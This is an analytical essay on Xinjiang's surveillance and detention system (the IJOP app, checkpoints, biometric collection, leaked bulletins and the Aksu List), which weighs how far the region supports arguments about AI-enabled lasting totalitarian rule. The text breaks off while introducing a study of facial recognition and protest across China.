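# Xinjiang's surveillance system as a preview of AI-enabled totalitarian control

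## Cameras, checkpoints and compulsory records in Xinjiang

From late 2016, the authorities in Xinjiang, a region in the far west of China, combined cameras, checkpoints and compulsory biometric records with a police data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which gathers data about residents and alerts officials to people it flags. They used these together to select Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims for investigation and detention. Writers on the long-term risks of artificial intelligence cite Xinjiang as an early sign of how AI could make repressive rule last and spread, since software can now do some of the watching and record-matching that police states used to need people for. But a good part of the system in Xinjiang consists of police officers, identity cards and blood samples.

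Xinjiang covers a sixth of China's territory and has 25.85 million inhabitants, according to the UN human rights office's assessment (OHCHR 2022). The Uyghurs, a mostly Sunni Muslim people who speak a Turkic language, fell from over 75 per cent of the population at the 1953 census to about 45 per cent now. The Han, China's majority people, rose from 7 per cent to about 42 per cent, largely through migration that government policies encouraged. Kazakhs, Kyrgyz and other smaller Muslim peoples also live there. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch's study of the mobile app officials use to work with the IJOP, puts the number of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims at 13 million.

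### From the Urumqi riots to the camps

In July 2009 riots broke out in Urumqi, the regional capital, and the government responded by increasing surveillance and recruiting more police. In 2014 attackers bombed a market in the city, and that May the government launched its "Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism". The violence was real, but outsiders cannot easily judge its scale or causes because the government tightly controls information about it. Human Rights Watch considers it unclear how far the attacks involved foreign groups and how far they grew out of local or even personal grievances. Some Uyghurs fought in armed groups in Afghanistan and Syria, and OHCHR notes that this worried other governments as well as China's.

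Human Rights Watch (2026) dates the sharp escalation to 29 August 2016, when Chen Quanguo, a former Communist Party secretary in Tibet, became party secretary in Xinjiang. A year later Chen issued a directive demanding round-the-clock surveillance with "no blind spots, no gaps, no blanks unfilled". By then the authorities were sending very large numbers of people to political education camps, where guards held them without trial for indoctrination.

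The number of people detained in Xinjiang is still an estimate. ChinaFile's *Where Did the One Million Figure for Detentions in Xinjiang's Camps Come From?* (2019) traces how researchers, without an official count, converged on about one million. One estimate extrapolates from leaked government data. In a 2021 investigation also carried by the Pulitzer Center, BuzzFeed News used satellite images to estimate that the buildings could hold at least 1.01 million people at once, more than one in 25 residents. It is reassuring that the leak and the images give the same order of magnitude, but the estimates measure slightly different things. Some are of the people in camps at one moment, others are of everyone who passed through a camp or prison over several years, and BuzzFeed's is of the buildings' capacity.

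### What each part of the system collects

Chen brought "convenience police stations" from Tibet. These small posts on street corners form a dense network across the region's towns and are among the most visible parts of the surveillance system. Xinjiang also uses a "grid system", which officials first tried in Beijing in 2004. It divides the population into geometric units for closer surveillance and for delivering services. Neither the police stations nor the grid system depends on sophisticated software.

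Some of the region's cameras have facial recognition, and some have infrared so that they work at night. "Wifi sniffers" collect the unique network addresses of phones, computers and other devices. At checkpoints, people put their identity card on a reader and look into a camera. They may not know that gates called "data doors" also record their phone's network address and its IMEI, the handset's serial number. One such gate stood at the entrance to the Aq Mosque in Urumqi in 2018. Police also searched phones by hand. Nurmuhemmet, a driver who left Xinjiang in 2017, told Human Rights Watch that officers stopped him, plugged his iPhone into a cable and gave it back after five minutes without showing him what they were looking for.

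On 1 July 2016, Xinjiang began to introduce "real-name" refuelling at petrol stations. A device at the entrance recognises the number plate, and the driver has to swipe an identity card before filling up, so the police learn who is actually driving the car. Residential compounds and schools pass on data from their visitor registers. The IJOP also seems to draw on parcel records that contain the recipient's name and phone number, along with X-ray photographs of the package.

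Human Rights Watch based this account on procurement documents, interviews and the app's code. It never saw the central system, which it calls "largely a black box". The evidence is therefore stronger on what the police bought and what data the app is designed to receive than on how well any of it worked.

Under the Strike Hard Campaign, the authorities collected DNA samples, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from all residents aged 12 to 65, and they required a voice sample from anyone applying for a passport. Police elsewhere in China have also taken DNA from people with no link to a crime, but Human Rights Watch found no other region that had compelled its population to give such samples on this scale. The US company Thermo Fisher Scientific supplied some of the DNA sequencers, and it announced in February 2019 that it would stop selling to the Xinjiang police.

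### One number, many gates

Most of these records are of modest use on their own, but the national identification number links them. Every citizen has a card with this number and needs it for many public and private services. The card reader at the petrol pump reads the number directly. A number plate can be traced to the car's registered owner, and a phone account to its subscriber, which gives that person's number. The biometric files are linked to it too. An official can search the app by name, ID number, building address or the household's utility account, and can open a person's "full profile" with a superior's approval.

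The same number lets checkpoints treat people differently. Officials describe the checkpoints as "filters" or "sieves". Depending on how much of a threat the authorities think someone poses, they may bar that person from leaving China, leaving the district of registration, entering public places, or leaving the house. The most severe restrictions are prison and the camps. When a checkpoint picks someone out, the IJOP app tells the officer to collect information, hold the person for questioning, or make an arrest immediately.

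After the authorities released Ehmet from a camp in 2017, his card set off a sound at police checkpoints whenever he tried to leave his home district. Nur's relatives reported that their cards had set off the machines ever since Nur's detention, though they had not been detained themselves. ChinaFile's *'Because There Were Cameras, I Didn't Ask Any Questions'* (2020) describes how Vera Zhou, a University of Washington student, set off an alarm when she scanned her card at a shopping mall checkpoint in the summer of 2019. Outside her own police precinct, she normally pretended to be a wealthy Han student who had forgotten her card, but that day she forgot to do so.

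Under Mao Zedong, too, the police could detain people for leaving the place where they were registered. Most of those controls lapsed after 1979, because a market economy needs workers who can move. Human Rights Watch argues that the new system again gives the authorities a Mao-era degree of control, but lets them vary the restrictions from person to person, so they can keep some people in place while workers in general can still move.

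### What a face match can tell the police

Facial recognition software only measures how similar two faces look. It turns an image of a face into a list of numbers, compares that list with one made from a stored photograph, and reports a match if the two are closer than a threshold someone has chosen. The IJOP app uses software from the Chinese company Face++ in this way to check that the photo on an ID card shows the person holding it, or that the photos on two documents show the same person.

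Identifying an unknown face from a street camera is harder than checking a face against one card, because every stored photograph is another chance of error. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. This would rarely cause a problem at a gate, where the software makes one comparison per person, but each search through 13 million stored faces would return about 13 wrong people.

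In both cases, the match shows nothing about what the person intends. Alim, who had spent several weeks in a police detention centre for "disturbing social order", could go everywhere in the first week after his release. Then he walked into a mall and an orange alarm went off. The police told him to stay away from public places. When he protested that he had been free to move until then, an officer replied, "They update the list every day." Alim's face, card and phone need not have changed for the alarm to go off. The equipment identified him, but the list determined whether he was a suspect, and the IJOP's rules for compiling such lists are separate from recognition.

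Police in Xinjiang are also said to have tested "emotion recognition" software, which is meant to read a person's state of mind from their face, and some cameras are said to sort passers-by by ethnicity. Human Rights Watch lists neither function for the app. Since the app is not the camera network, this doesn't refute the claims, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on them. Even if they are true, police who can look up everyone's identity record have little need for cameras that guess ethnicity. The work on identifying ethnicity from DNA is better documented. In 2014, a Yale University geneticist shared samples with a researcher at China's Ministry of Public Security, and the collaboration enabled the ministry to identify Uyghurs from their genetic material.

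### The government's account and the UN assessment

The Chinese government presents all of this as lawful counter-terrorism. It stated in a March 2019 White Paper that since 2014 Xinjiang had broken up 1,588 violent and terrorist gangs, arrested 12,995 terrorists and seized 2,052 explosive devices. It says there has been no terrorist incident in the region since 2016. It calls the camps "vocational education and training centres" and says they offer leniency and rehabilitation to people whose offences are too minor for the criminal courts. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Xinjiang's governor announced in late 2019 that the people in them had "graduated". Chinese officials have dismissed leaked police and party files as fabrications.

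Some of this is hard to check, but the White Paper also gives a figure that fits poorly with its argument. Over the same years, the authorities punished 30,645 people for "illegal religious activities", more than twice the number of terrorists they arrested. OHCHR traced the problem to the law. Chinese rules target "extremism", whereas UN texts always specify "violent" extremism. From December 2014, local authorities handed out a list of 75 signs of extremism, which included a young man having a big beard and someone suddenly giving up drinking and smoking. The police, a prosecutor or a judge could each send a person to a training centre, and the law left it unclear how long the person might stay there or what they had to do to be released.

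The UN office had been asking for access to Xinjiang since 2018 and worked mostly from outside the region. It interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge, 26 of whom said they had been detainees or staff in facilities there since 2016. It also examined leaked documents, including the China Cables, the Karakax List and the Xinjiang Police Files, which the Chinese government dismisses entirely. The office verified some of the documents and judged them highly likely to be authentic. It could not verify others, and it based no finding on a leaked document alone.

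The UN human rights office concluded that the violations "may constitute international crimes", in particular crimes against humanity. Beijing rejected the assessment. The office is not a court, and no court has tried the question. Human Rights Watch goes further than the office and says that the repression amounts to crimes against humanity.

### Xinjiang in 2025 and 2026

Some of the camps appear to have closed, but that did not mean everyone in them went home. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute identified more than 380 suspected detention facilities from satellite images in 2020 and found that the authorities had converted some lower-security camps into formal detention centres or prisons.

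The courts had been filling prisons since 2017. Xinjiang Victims Database's *Life after prison?* (2026) describes this as a second track of mass detention, comparable in size to the camps and far less reported. Prosecutors often reused the same "evidence" word for word, and courts punished acts from decades earlier that had since become crimes. The average sentence is close to ten years and there have been no mass pardons, so many people sentenced in 2017 and 2018 are still in prison. The Financial Times' *How China is breaking apart a people and its culture* (2026) cites a count by the Uyghur Human Rights Project, an advocacy group, of more than 578,000 people prosecuted in Xinjiang between 2017 and 2022. The group compiled the count from official data, and it covers everyone prosecuted in the region, not only Uyghurs.

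Xinjiang Victims Database's *A review of pre-trial detention centers in Xinjiang* (2025) lists 199 centres, about a third of which are no longer in use. Some of the older ones are rubble, and some of the newest are too recent to show up fully on satellite maps. SBS News' *Satellite imagery reveals 'one of the largest detention campaigns since WWII'* (2026) describes facilities that are still expanding. But capacity is a poor guide to how many people are inside. Taipei Times (2021) reported that when officials let journalists into Urumqi No. 3 Detention Center, a complex comparable in size to New York's Rikers Island, one section was closed and the inmates filled only half the benches in their cells.

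Police purchases are the best recent evidence about surveillance in Xinjiang. Kondi (2026), in *Monitoring the Frontier*, a study for the Washington research group C4ADS, found that public security bureaus are the main buyers of surveillance equipment in Xinjiang and three other regions, and that they are acquiring AI-enabled biometric technology. The study draws on more than 300,000 procurement records, according to Tatlow and Feng (2026) in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*. An earlier C4ADS study (2026) of purchasing in Xinjiang in 2024 and 2025 found that a subsidiary of the state-owned China Telecom was running at least four data centres in the region and serving entities designated as military or intelligence agencies. Purchases do not show how the police use the equipment, but they make it unlikely that the surveillance system has been retired.

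Less is known about which checkpoints remain. Human Rights Watch lists mass surveillance among the continuing abuses but doesn't specify which gates or data doors still operate. Fewer checkpoints on the streets would be weak evidence that surveillance had eased, because the police keep the DNA and iris records they took in 2017 and can still use them to identify the same people.

Outsiders have few ways to find out more. Journalists work under heavy restrictions, and residents who talk to them risk detention. The authorities let selected Uyghurs from abroad make controlled visits, and some visitors say officials pressed them for information about activists in their new countries. The UN human rights office has given no substantive public update on its monitoring since 2022. Yalkun Uluyol, who researches China for Human Rights Watch, told SBS News that the authorities had detained or imprisoned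 nearly 30 members of his extended family at some point. His father disappeared in June 2018, and Uluyol has not heard from him since.

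## How the Integrated Joint Operations Platform selected people

Most of what outsiders know about how the IJOP picks people comes from a phone app. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy in early 2018 and later that year hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to take it apart and see what data it contained and how it worked. The copy was version 2.1.2.7762, published on 20 November 2017, when the mass detentions were well under way. Human Rights Watch produced dozens of screenshots from the app's code, and a person who knew the app recognised them.

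The researchers had no username or password and never connected to the police servers, so they could see many of the forms but none of the data. Where pages would not load, they read the source code, which contains the questions and menu options. The forms and code are good evidence of what the police wanted officials to ask, but they reveal little about how often the IJOP sent each kind of alert or about the central system, which selects people.

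According to procurement notices, a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor, supplied the IJOP. Hebei Far East Communication System Engineering, another company CETC owned at the time, developed the app. Human Rights Watch found the developer's copyright notice in the code and matched the app's digital certificate to another of the company's products. Neither CETC nor the developer answered Human Rights Watch's letters.

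Human Rights Watch also wrongly stated in the first edition of its report, in May 2019, that the app used software from Face++ to compare faces with ID photos. Megvii, the company that owns Face++, replied that the account in the code had never been active, and Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Face++ code did not work. The code was in the log-in function and was not connected to the screens that police would use. The app does compare faces with ID photos, but the corrected edition names no supplier for that function, and accounts that credit it to Face++ repeat the error. Megvii does sell to the police elsewhere, and it advertises a security system "used in 32 provincial and municipal police bureaus".

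### What officials enter and what they receive

Officials use the app to enter data about people, file reports, and carry out investigations that the IJOP orders. To enter data, they first choose the setting from a menu that includes home visits, the street and political education camps. They then record the person's height, blood type, political affiliation and much else. In some settings they must also say whether the person belongs to one of 36 "person types".

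A few of the 36 types would interest police anywhere, such as people who know how to weld and make explosives. Others concern religion, such as unofficial imams, people who went on the Hajj without state permission, and people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". But many have no obvious link to religion or violence, such as people who have more children than the law allows, give up a smartphone, seldom use the front door, or are unwilling to "enjoy policies that benefit the people". One type covers households whose electricity meter number is missing from the data that officials collected on a home visit, so an official's oversight could put a family under suspicion. Another covers anyone who has been through political education, which made detention a reason for further suspicion.

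The app also lists 51 "suspicious" internet tools, and officials record the account names of people who use them. Most are foreign messaging services, such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Viber, or virtual private networks, which people in China use to get around the state's internet controls. The list includes iMessage, which comes with every iPhone. No Chinese law made it a crime to use any of these. Inzhu, who lives abroad, told Human Rights Watch that police in Xinjiang found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He explained that new phones in the country where he lived came with it installed. The police asked for a receipt and she sent one, but shortly afterwards the authorities took him to a camp.

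To file a report, an officer describes a suspicious person, vehicle, object or event, gives the location and any ID or licence plate number, and attaches photos or recordings. The IJOP also sends "investigative missions" to officials' phones, each with a person's details and the problem to look into. The official questions the person or their relatives, fills in a feedback form and says whether the police should investigate further. Staying abroad "too long" or using an unusual amount of electricity can lead to a mission.

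Many missions concern people who have done nothing unusual themselves. For example, the IJOP sends officials to visit the relatives of someone who has opened a new phone account or who left the country three days ago. The officials record family members' names, ID numbers and phone numbers, which gives the IJOP more people to connect.

The IJOP also sends out missions when a phone, an ID card or a car goes "off-grid", meaning the system has lost track of it. The official picks an explanation from a menu. For ID cards, the options include "subjected to criminal detention" and "subjected to political education", which suggests that the central system did not always have a record of people the authorities were already holding.

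When a checkpoint flags someone, the officer has to record in the app whether the person had permission to leave their home district and why they are travelling. The options for the reason are "doing business", "going to school", "no reasonable explanation" and "other", so visiting a friend would presumably fall under one of the last two. The officer then enters the details of everyone travelling with that person.

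### A borrowed car at the petrol station

If a woman borrows her brother's car and swipes her own ID card when she stops for petrol, the IJOP sends an official an alert about a "mismatch between the person and the vehicle", because the number plate is registered to her brother. The official can see when and how often the car has been to petrol stations. The official asks about the car and picks a reason from a menu: borrowed, bought or sold, rental, hired, or other. Then the official decides whether the matter is suspicious and whether the police should investigate. Human Rights Watch recreated the alert on screen but knows the reply form only from the code.

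Such a rule has a security argument behind it, because a car that the police cannot trace to its driver would be useful to an attacker. Xinjiang's commerce department said in a notice that criminals might use second-hand cars to endanger public safety, and that car markets therefore upload buyers' and sellers' identity documents to the traffic police. But relatives often borrow each other's cars, and an attacker would also claim to have borrowed the car. Nothing in the menu helps the official tell the two apart, so the decision is likely to depend on what the official already thinks of the woman and her family, and on what superiors expect.

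### How much of it was AI

In this case, the software compares two ID numbers, which computers could do decades ago. Human Rights Watch found that much of the IJOP seems to work this way, using "if a, then b" rules, and concluded that it may be less sophisticated than the authorities advertise. The organization could not tell whether the central system also used more advanced analysis.

The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) describes the system very differently. In 2019 it published the China Cables, leaked documents that include four IJOP bulletins from June 2017, and reported that the system uses artificial intelligence to select entire categories of residents for detention. James Mulvenon, an expert on classified Chinese documents who works for a US intelligence contractor, told ICIJ that the IJOP was a "cybernetic brain" that substitutes AI for human judgement.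 Yet in the same article, ICIJ calls the method for compiling the lists an "as-yet-unknown algorithm". Mulvenon's expertise is a good reason to trust the documents, but nothing in the article indicates that he had seen the software.

One of the bulletins does hint at more than single rules. In the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), the party body in charge of the crackdown explains that one person can have many "tags", and that officials should choose between criminal detention, the camps, interrogation and lighter control according to "harmful weights". Belonging to a group whose members have many tags raises the risk level. This sounds like a points score. In its simplest form, the score would be

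w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is 1 if a tag applies to the person and 0 if it does not, and each w is the weight of that tag. If police officials chose the weights, this is a checklist with points. If software estimated them from past cases, it is a basic kind of machine learning. The bulletin does not settle which it was.

The difference matters because software can learn to predict an outcome only from cases where someone has recorded that outcome. The police had records of few proven attackers but of very many people whom officials had detained. A system trained on the detention records would learn to predict whom officials detain, so its choices would look right to those same officials.

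Some of the equipment that feeds the IJOP, such as cameras with facial recognition, uses AI, and CETC hoped to go further. Researchers from the company and the Xinjiang police published an article on using a person's electricity consumption to predict their political threat level. In 2017 CETC opened a laboratory in Urumqi with the police, and its list of research topics suggests an interest in "reality mining", the use of phone and checkpoint data to study whom people talk to and where they go. Those were research plans, however, and the evidence about the IJOP itself suggests a very large database with simple rules and perhaps a points score. It still counts as predictive policing, which only means using data to choose whom or where to police before any crime is known.

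### What the leaked figures measure

The central system also ran searches that do not appear among the app's 51 tools. The Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017) concerns people who used Zapya, a file-sharing app, to spread violent or extremist recordings. Zapya works without an internet connection, and ICIJ's *How China Targets Uighurs One by One for Using a Mobile App* reports that its developer encourages users to download the Quran and share religious teachings. According to The Irish Times' *China Cables*, the search found 1,869,100 Uyghur users in about a year, of whom 32, or about one in 58,000, had "joined terrorist organisations". Even if the police were right about all 32, having Zapya on a phone was almost no evidence against its owner.

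Bulletin No. 14 contains the best figures on what happened to people the IJOP flagged. Between 19 and 25 June 2017, the platform sent officials in southern Xinjiang the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". The officials sent 15,683 of them to the camps and criminally detained 706. They put 2,096 under preventive surveillance and listed 5,508 as "temporarily unable to be detained". These categories do not account for the other 419 people.

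Officials had therefore detained 67 per cent of the people on the list by the end of the week. Excluding the 5,508 people they could not yet detain and the 419 unexplained cases, the share is 89 per cent. The Irish Times concludes that the authorities considered almost everyone on the list worthy of detention. This is right if they meant to detain the 5,508 later, as the bulletin's wording suggests. ICIJ notes that officials could not find some people, that others had died but their ID cards were still being used by someone else, and that some students and public officials were "difficult to handle". The bulletin does not include being cleared among its four outcomes.

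The 67 per cent figure measures how readily officials detained people whose names they received. It doesn't measure the IJOP's accuracy, because the bulletin has no figure for how many of the 24,412 were planning violence. Its companion, Bulletin No. 2, told officials to send certain people with foreign ties to the camps if suspicion of terrorism "cannot be ruled out". Officials who followed that standard would have detained many people even if the IJOP had drawn the names at random.

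The results also differed widely between the four prefectures, although the same system supplied the names.

| Prefecture | Flagged | Sent to camps | Criminally detained | Share detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotan | 3,282 | 2,475 | 542 | 92% |
| Kashgar | 16,354 | 11,165 | none listed | 68% |
| Aksu | 2,380 | 1,306 | 79 | 58% |
| Kizilsu | 2,596 | 737 | 85 | 32% |

A person on the list was almost three times as likely to end up in detention in Hotan as in Kizilsu. The attitude of local officials is probably part of the reason, though people in Kizilsu may also have been harder to find, or the cases there may have been weaker. The four counts of flagged people add up to 200 more than the bulletin's total, so at least one figure is wrong, but the error is too small to explain the gap.

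All this assumes the bulletins are genuine, which the Chinese government denies. They reached ICIJ through a chain of exiled Uyghurs. Mulvenon found that they matched every template for classified Chinese documents he had seen, and former detainees corroborated what the bulletins describe.

### The Aksu List

The bulletins contain totals but few individual cases. The best source for those is a spreadsheet headed "List of IJOP Trainees", which Radio Free Asia's Uyghur Service obtained from an anonymous source in Xinjiang in late 2018. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses it under the name of the Aksu List. The spreadsheet names over 2,000 people from one part of Aksu prefecture, all apparently Uyghurs, and gives the date each was detained in a camp and the reason, usually in a sentence or two.

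Human Rights Watch tested whether the list was authentic. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 people on it as immediate family. Of nearly 200 ID numbers, two also appeared on an official court blacklist, about the same rate as for the Karakax List. Of 27 Chinese mobile numbers, 14 led to WeChat accounts, most of which seemed to belong to Uyghurs from Aksu. A search of court verdicts for 20 people with listed convictions found nothing, but the court database has large gaps. The source of the list had also supplied recordings, and their embedded coordinates pointed to a known camp. The two matching ID numbers prove little, but the relatives and the recordings make a forgery unlikely.

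About 10 per cent of the people on the list were in a camp for "terrorism" or "extremism". The authorities did not allege that any of them had committed, plotted or supported violence. Only about one in five of this group, or 2 per cent of everyone on the list, had themselves downloaded or shared forbidden material. The others were related to someone who had, or to someone detained for terrorism or extremism. The list does not describe what the forbidden material contained.

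The other reasons include praying and travelling, and some are very slight. Officials detained one man for having studied the Quran in the mid-1980s, and a woman for one trip to Kashgar and one overnight stay in Hotan, both in 2013. Another person had lost an ID card that someone else then used. Some entries simply describe people born after 1980 as untrustworthy, and one says that suspicion of the man "cannot be eliminated".

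The entry for a woman whom Human Rights Watch calls "Ms. T" shows how a phone record could lead to a camp. The IJOP had flagged her for "links to sensitive countries" because she received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, and the list gives their length to the second. When Human Rights Watch called the number, Ms. T's sister answered. She said police had interrogated Ms. T around the time of the recorded detention and had asked specifically about her sister abroad. The sisters have had no direct contact since, but the sister abroad heard through an intermediary that Ms. T was working in a factory and could go home only on weekends. She believes the work is forced because Ms. T had been training for a different career.

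Unlike the bulletin, the list contains only people whom officials detained, so it cannot show how many others the IJOP flagged for similar calls but officials did not detain.

### The officials who did the checking

These checks took a lot of work. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 cadres (officials from government agencies, state companies and public institutions) to visit and watch residents. About 1.1 million officials took part in a related programme, "Becoming Family", which began in October 2016 and required them to stay regularly in Turkic Muslims' homes. During these visits they entered the families' data into the IJOP app and similar apps. Human Rights Watch was unsure how long the authorities could keep this up, but presumed they might later automate some of the data collection.

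The app also monitors the officials who use it. It logs their location when they submit information, shows their progress on IJOP tasks on a page called "my score", and lets superiors track what they do. Officials who failed to complete their tasks had reason to be afraid, particularly if they belonged to an ethnic minority, because the Strike Hard Campaign also detained officials considered disloyal.

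In mid-2019 an official who had worked with the IJOP told Human Rights Watch that officials at first arrested people who had spread terrorist videos, sent or received money for a militant group, or taken part in riots. Later every area had an arrest quota, the official said, "and so we began to arrest people randomly". They arrested drunks, people who quarrelled with their neighbours and people they thought lazy, and accused them of extremism. If this was common, officials may have invented some of the reasons given in documents such as the Aksu List in order to meet their quotas.

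The same official described how colleagues faked the checks. When the IJOP lost track of a villager, they went to his house and suggested to him that he had been working in the fields and had not gone anywhere. If he agreed, they entered that in the app and reported that everything was fine. They did "all other verification tasks" the same way, because they could never have finished them properly. The official said that by then everyone wanted to leave.

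This account comes from one anonymous person, but it fits a complaint the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command had already made in June 2017, when it found "mediocre handling" in the checks and demanded more effort. Faking could protect a villager whom a stricter official would have sent to a camp. It also filled the IJOP with answers that officials had made up, which the central system had no obvious way to tell from real ones.

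## The argument from Xinjiang to lasting totalitarian rule

The officials who ran the checks in Xinjiang got tired, missed people and made up answers. Writers who treat the region as a warning think that AI could one day do this work without tiring, and that a regime with such help might never fall. The claim about a lasting regime goes far beyond anything in the leaked files, and much of the reasoning behind it comes from people who were not writing about Xinjiang.

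### The forces that end regimes

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Stephen Clare's profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sets out the general argument. A totalitarian regime forces the whole population into complete subservience to the state. Stable totalitarianism is a totalitarian regime that lasts for many centuries, for millennia or forever. To ruin the long-term future, such a regime would have to emerge, dominate at least a substantial part of the world, and then entrench itself so securely that the forces that usually end regimes could no longer end it.

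Clare names three of these forces. The first is external competition. Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge. The second is resistance at home, from rival groups or the public. The third is succession, because a new leader may loosen the system. The Soviet Union collapsed a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. No oppressive regime has lasted unchanged for much more than a century.

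AI could weaken three threats to totalitarian rule: foreign rivals, internal resistance and the dictator's death. A state far ahead in AI might conquer its rivals or frighten them into obedience. Surveillance and lie detection could expose a resistance movement while it was still small. A dictator could also put an AI system in charge of the army and the police, with orders to keep pursuing the same goals after the dictator's death. Copies of the system and error-correcting software would stop those goals from changing.

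Clare puts the risk over roughly the next century at about 0.3 per cent, by multiplying three guesses. They are the chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, the chance that someone then tries it, and the chance that the attempt succeeds:

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.003

Clare says all three numbers are very uncertain. An earlier version of the estimate was apparently about 1 in 30,000, roughly a hundred times lower, and dividing each number by four and a half would produce a drop of that size. The calculation is more useful for seeing how much a piece of evidence would change the estimate. If Xinjiang convinced someone that entrenchment was twice as likely to be technically possible, the total would rise only to about 0.6 per cent.

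The last factor may be too low, though. Clare expects most countries to resist a totalitarian superpower because it would be bad for them, but autocracies often help each other, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s. The response to Xinjiang is another example. According to *Data Leviathan*, a 2019 Human Rights Watch essay in the New York Review of Books, 24 governments criticised the detentions at the UN Human Rights Council that July, and China answered with a statement of support from countries including Russia, Saudi Arabia, Syria and North Korea.

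A regime also doesn't have to defeat every rival to stay in power. In the scenario of Clare's that Xinjiang most resembles, the government of a single large country uses AI and surveillance to rule its own people indefinitely. The 5 per cent figure fits this scenario badly, because it is the chance that a regime both gains a decisive advantage over its rivals and becomes entrenched.

The idea that surveillance could prolong tyranny is older than the system in Xinjiang. In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of the argument in an April 2024 version of the profile, better surveillance would help such a government, as would having no freer countries for its subjects to compare it with. Caplan's estimate falls to 0.1 per cent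 if the number of countries does not decrease, and rises to 25 per cent if only one country is left. His estimates therefore give much more reason to worry about world government than about Xinjiang.

The philosopher Toby Ord gives AI more weight in *The Precipice* (2020), because it could automate the detailed monitoring of public places and the internet. He adds that technology also helps rebels, for example through encrypted messages, and that the two effects might balance. Xinjiang is a discouraging example, because police there treated having an encrypted messaging app as suspicious in itself, and encryption doesn't hide the app from an officer who is holding the phone.

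### Who makes the connection to Xinjiang

Neither the September 2025 text of Clare's profile nor 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, by Rose Hadshar, mentions Xinjiang or the Uyghurs. Clare writes in general terms that surveillance may make it "nearly impossible to build resistance movements". Hadshar's argument is mainly about automation. If machines did all economic and military work, people would have no labour to withhold and no force to use, so strikes and uprisings would achieve nothing. Xinjiang has not reached that point, and the authorities there still want people's labour, as the case of Ms. T and her factory job suggests.

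Ross Andersen's *The Panopticon Is Already Here* (The Atlantic, 2020) treats Xinjiang as a crude version of a system that Xi Jinping could extend across China and sell abroad. An essay in The New York Review of Books goes further, calling Xinjiang "a new totalitarianism" based on collecting and analysing information about people rather than on state ownership of the economy. The essay warns that other governments will copy this model. It also says that many of the systems "do not yet work as intended", because frontline officers have little motivation to collect data accurately and different companies' products are not fully compatible.

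The most recent of these texts is *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei mentions the "repression of Uyghurs" as a case where China has already used AI surveillance, and says the Chinese Communist Party has "hands down the clearest path" to AI-enabled totalitarianism. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, so Amodei has a commercial interest in this view. But the essay also gives a reason to think that AI-enabled totalitarianism could be worse than Xinjiang. Amodei writes that autocracies today need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits on how inhumane they are willing to be. An autocracy that used AI instead would not have those limits.

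### From one region to a regime that lasts

To get from Xinjiang to lasting totalitarian rule, the argument needs roughly these premises:

1. The system in Xinjiang stopped people from organising against the state.
2. Technology did much of this, and not just police and camps.
3. Methods that worked on a minority in one region would also work on a whole country, even in a crisis.
4. AI will be able to replace the officials the system still needs.
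5. A regime that is safe from its own people would also survive foreign rivals and the death of its leader.

The first is probably true. The government says there has been no terrorist incident in Xinjiang since 2016, and although it controls information tightly, it would struggle to hide a large revolt. Fear of the system seems to have been part of the reason. According to the essay in The New York Review of Books, a Uyghur man who knew the IJOP app from his time in Xinjiang was frightened to find that it had recorded a place he went secretly at night. He had once entered a friend's ID number, and the app returned "immediate arrest". Someone who has seen that is unlikely to hold secret meetings, even if the system is much less capable than he fears.

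It is much harder to tell how far technology was responsible. The camps, the new police posts and most of the checkpoints appeared within a year or two of each other, and no similar region had the camps but not the cameras. If the authorities detained a million people out of 13 million, they might have ended organised resistance without any software. The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that Chinese surveillance in general depends more on organisation and informants than on advanced technology.

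Extending the same methods to a whole country would be a very different task. In Xinjiang, about 1.1 million officials took part in the home stays, about one for every 12 Turkic Muslims. At that ratio, China would need nearly 120 million officials to cover its 1.4 billion people. Xinjiang could also rely on a strong central state for money and staff, but a government facing a national crisis would have no such outside help. Regimes often fall when soldiers refuse to shoot or part of the leadership changes sides, and neither has happened in China since the system was built.

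Xinjiang also provides little evidence about whether totalitarian control survives a change of leader, since Xi has led China throughout. China's earlier history is more informative, and it suggests that such control can weaken. After Mao died, his successors wanted a market economy and gradually loosened the controls on movement.

No foreign rival has tried to end Beijing's control of the region by force. Foreign criticism has had some effect on how officials present the camps. They organised tours for diplomats and journalists, and on one tour detainees had to sing "If You're Happy and You Know It" in English. But a state's power over its own minorities is not evidence that it could dominate other states.

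Removing even one of the three forces would be bad enough, as a defender of the argument could reply, but it may extend a regime's life only modestly. Suppose, for illustration, that foreign rivals, internal resistance and succession each have a 1 in 180 chance of ending a regime in any given year. The combined chance is about 1 in 60, so the regime lasts 60 years on average. If surveillance removed internal resistance completely, the chance would fall to 1 in 90 and the average would rise to 90 years. That would be terrible for the people who lived under the regime, but far short of a thousand years. The real effect could be larger because the forces are not independent. For example, a new leader who faces no pressure from below has less reason to reform.

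### Facial recognition and protest elsewhere in China

Evidence from Xinjiang alone can't separate the effect of the technology from the effect of the camps, but data from the whole country can help. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied facial recognition across China's prefectures, the level of government below the province. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. They also searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases of facial recognition by the police and other public security agencies.

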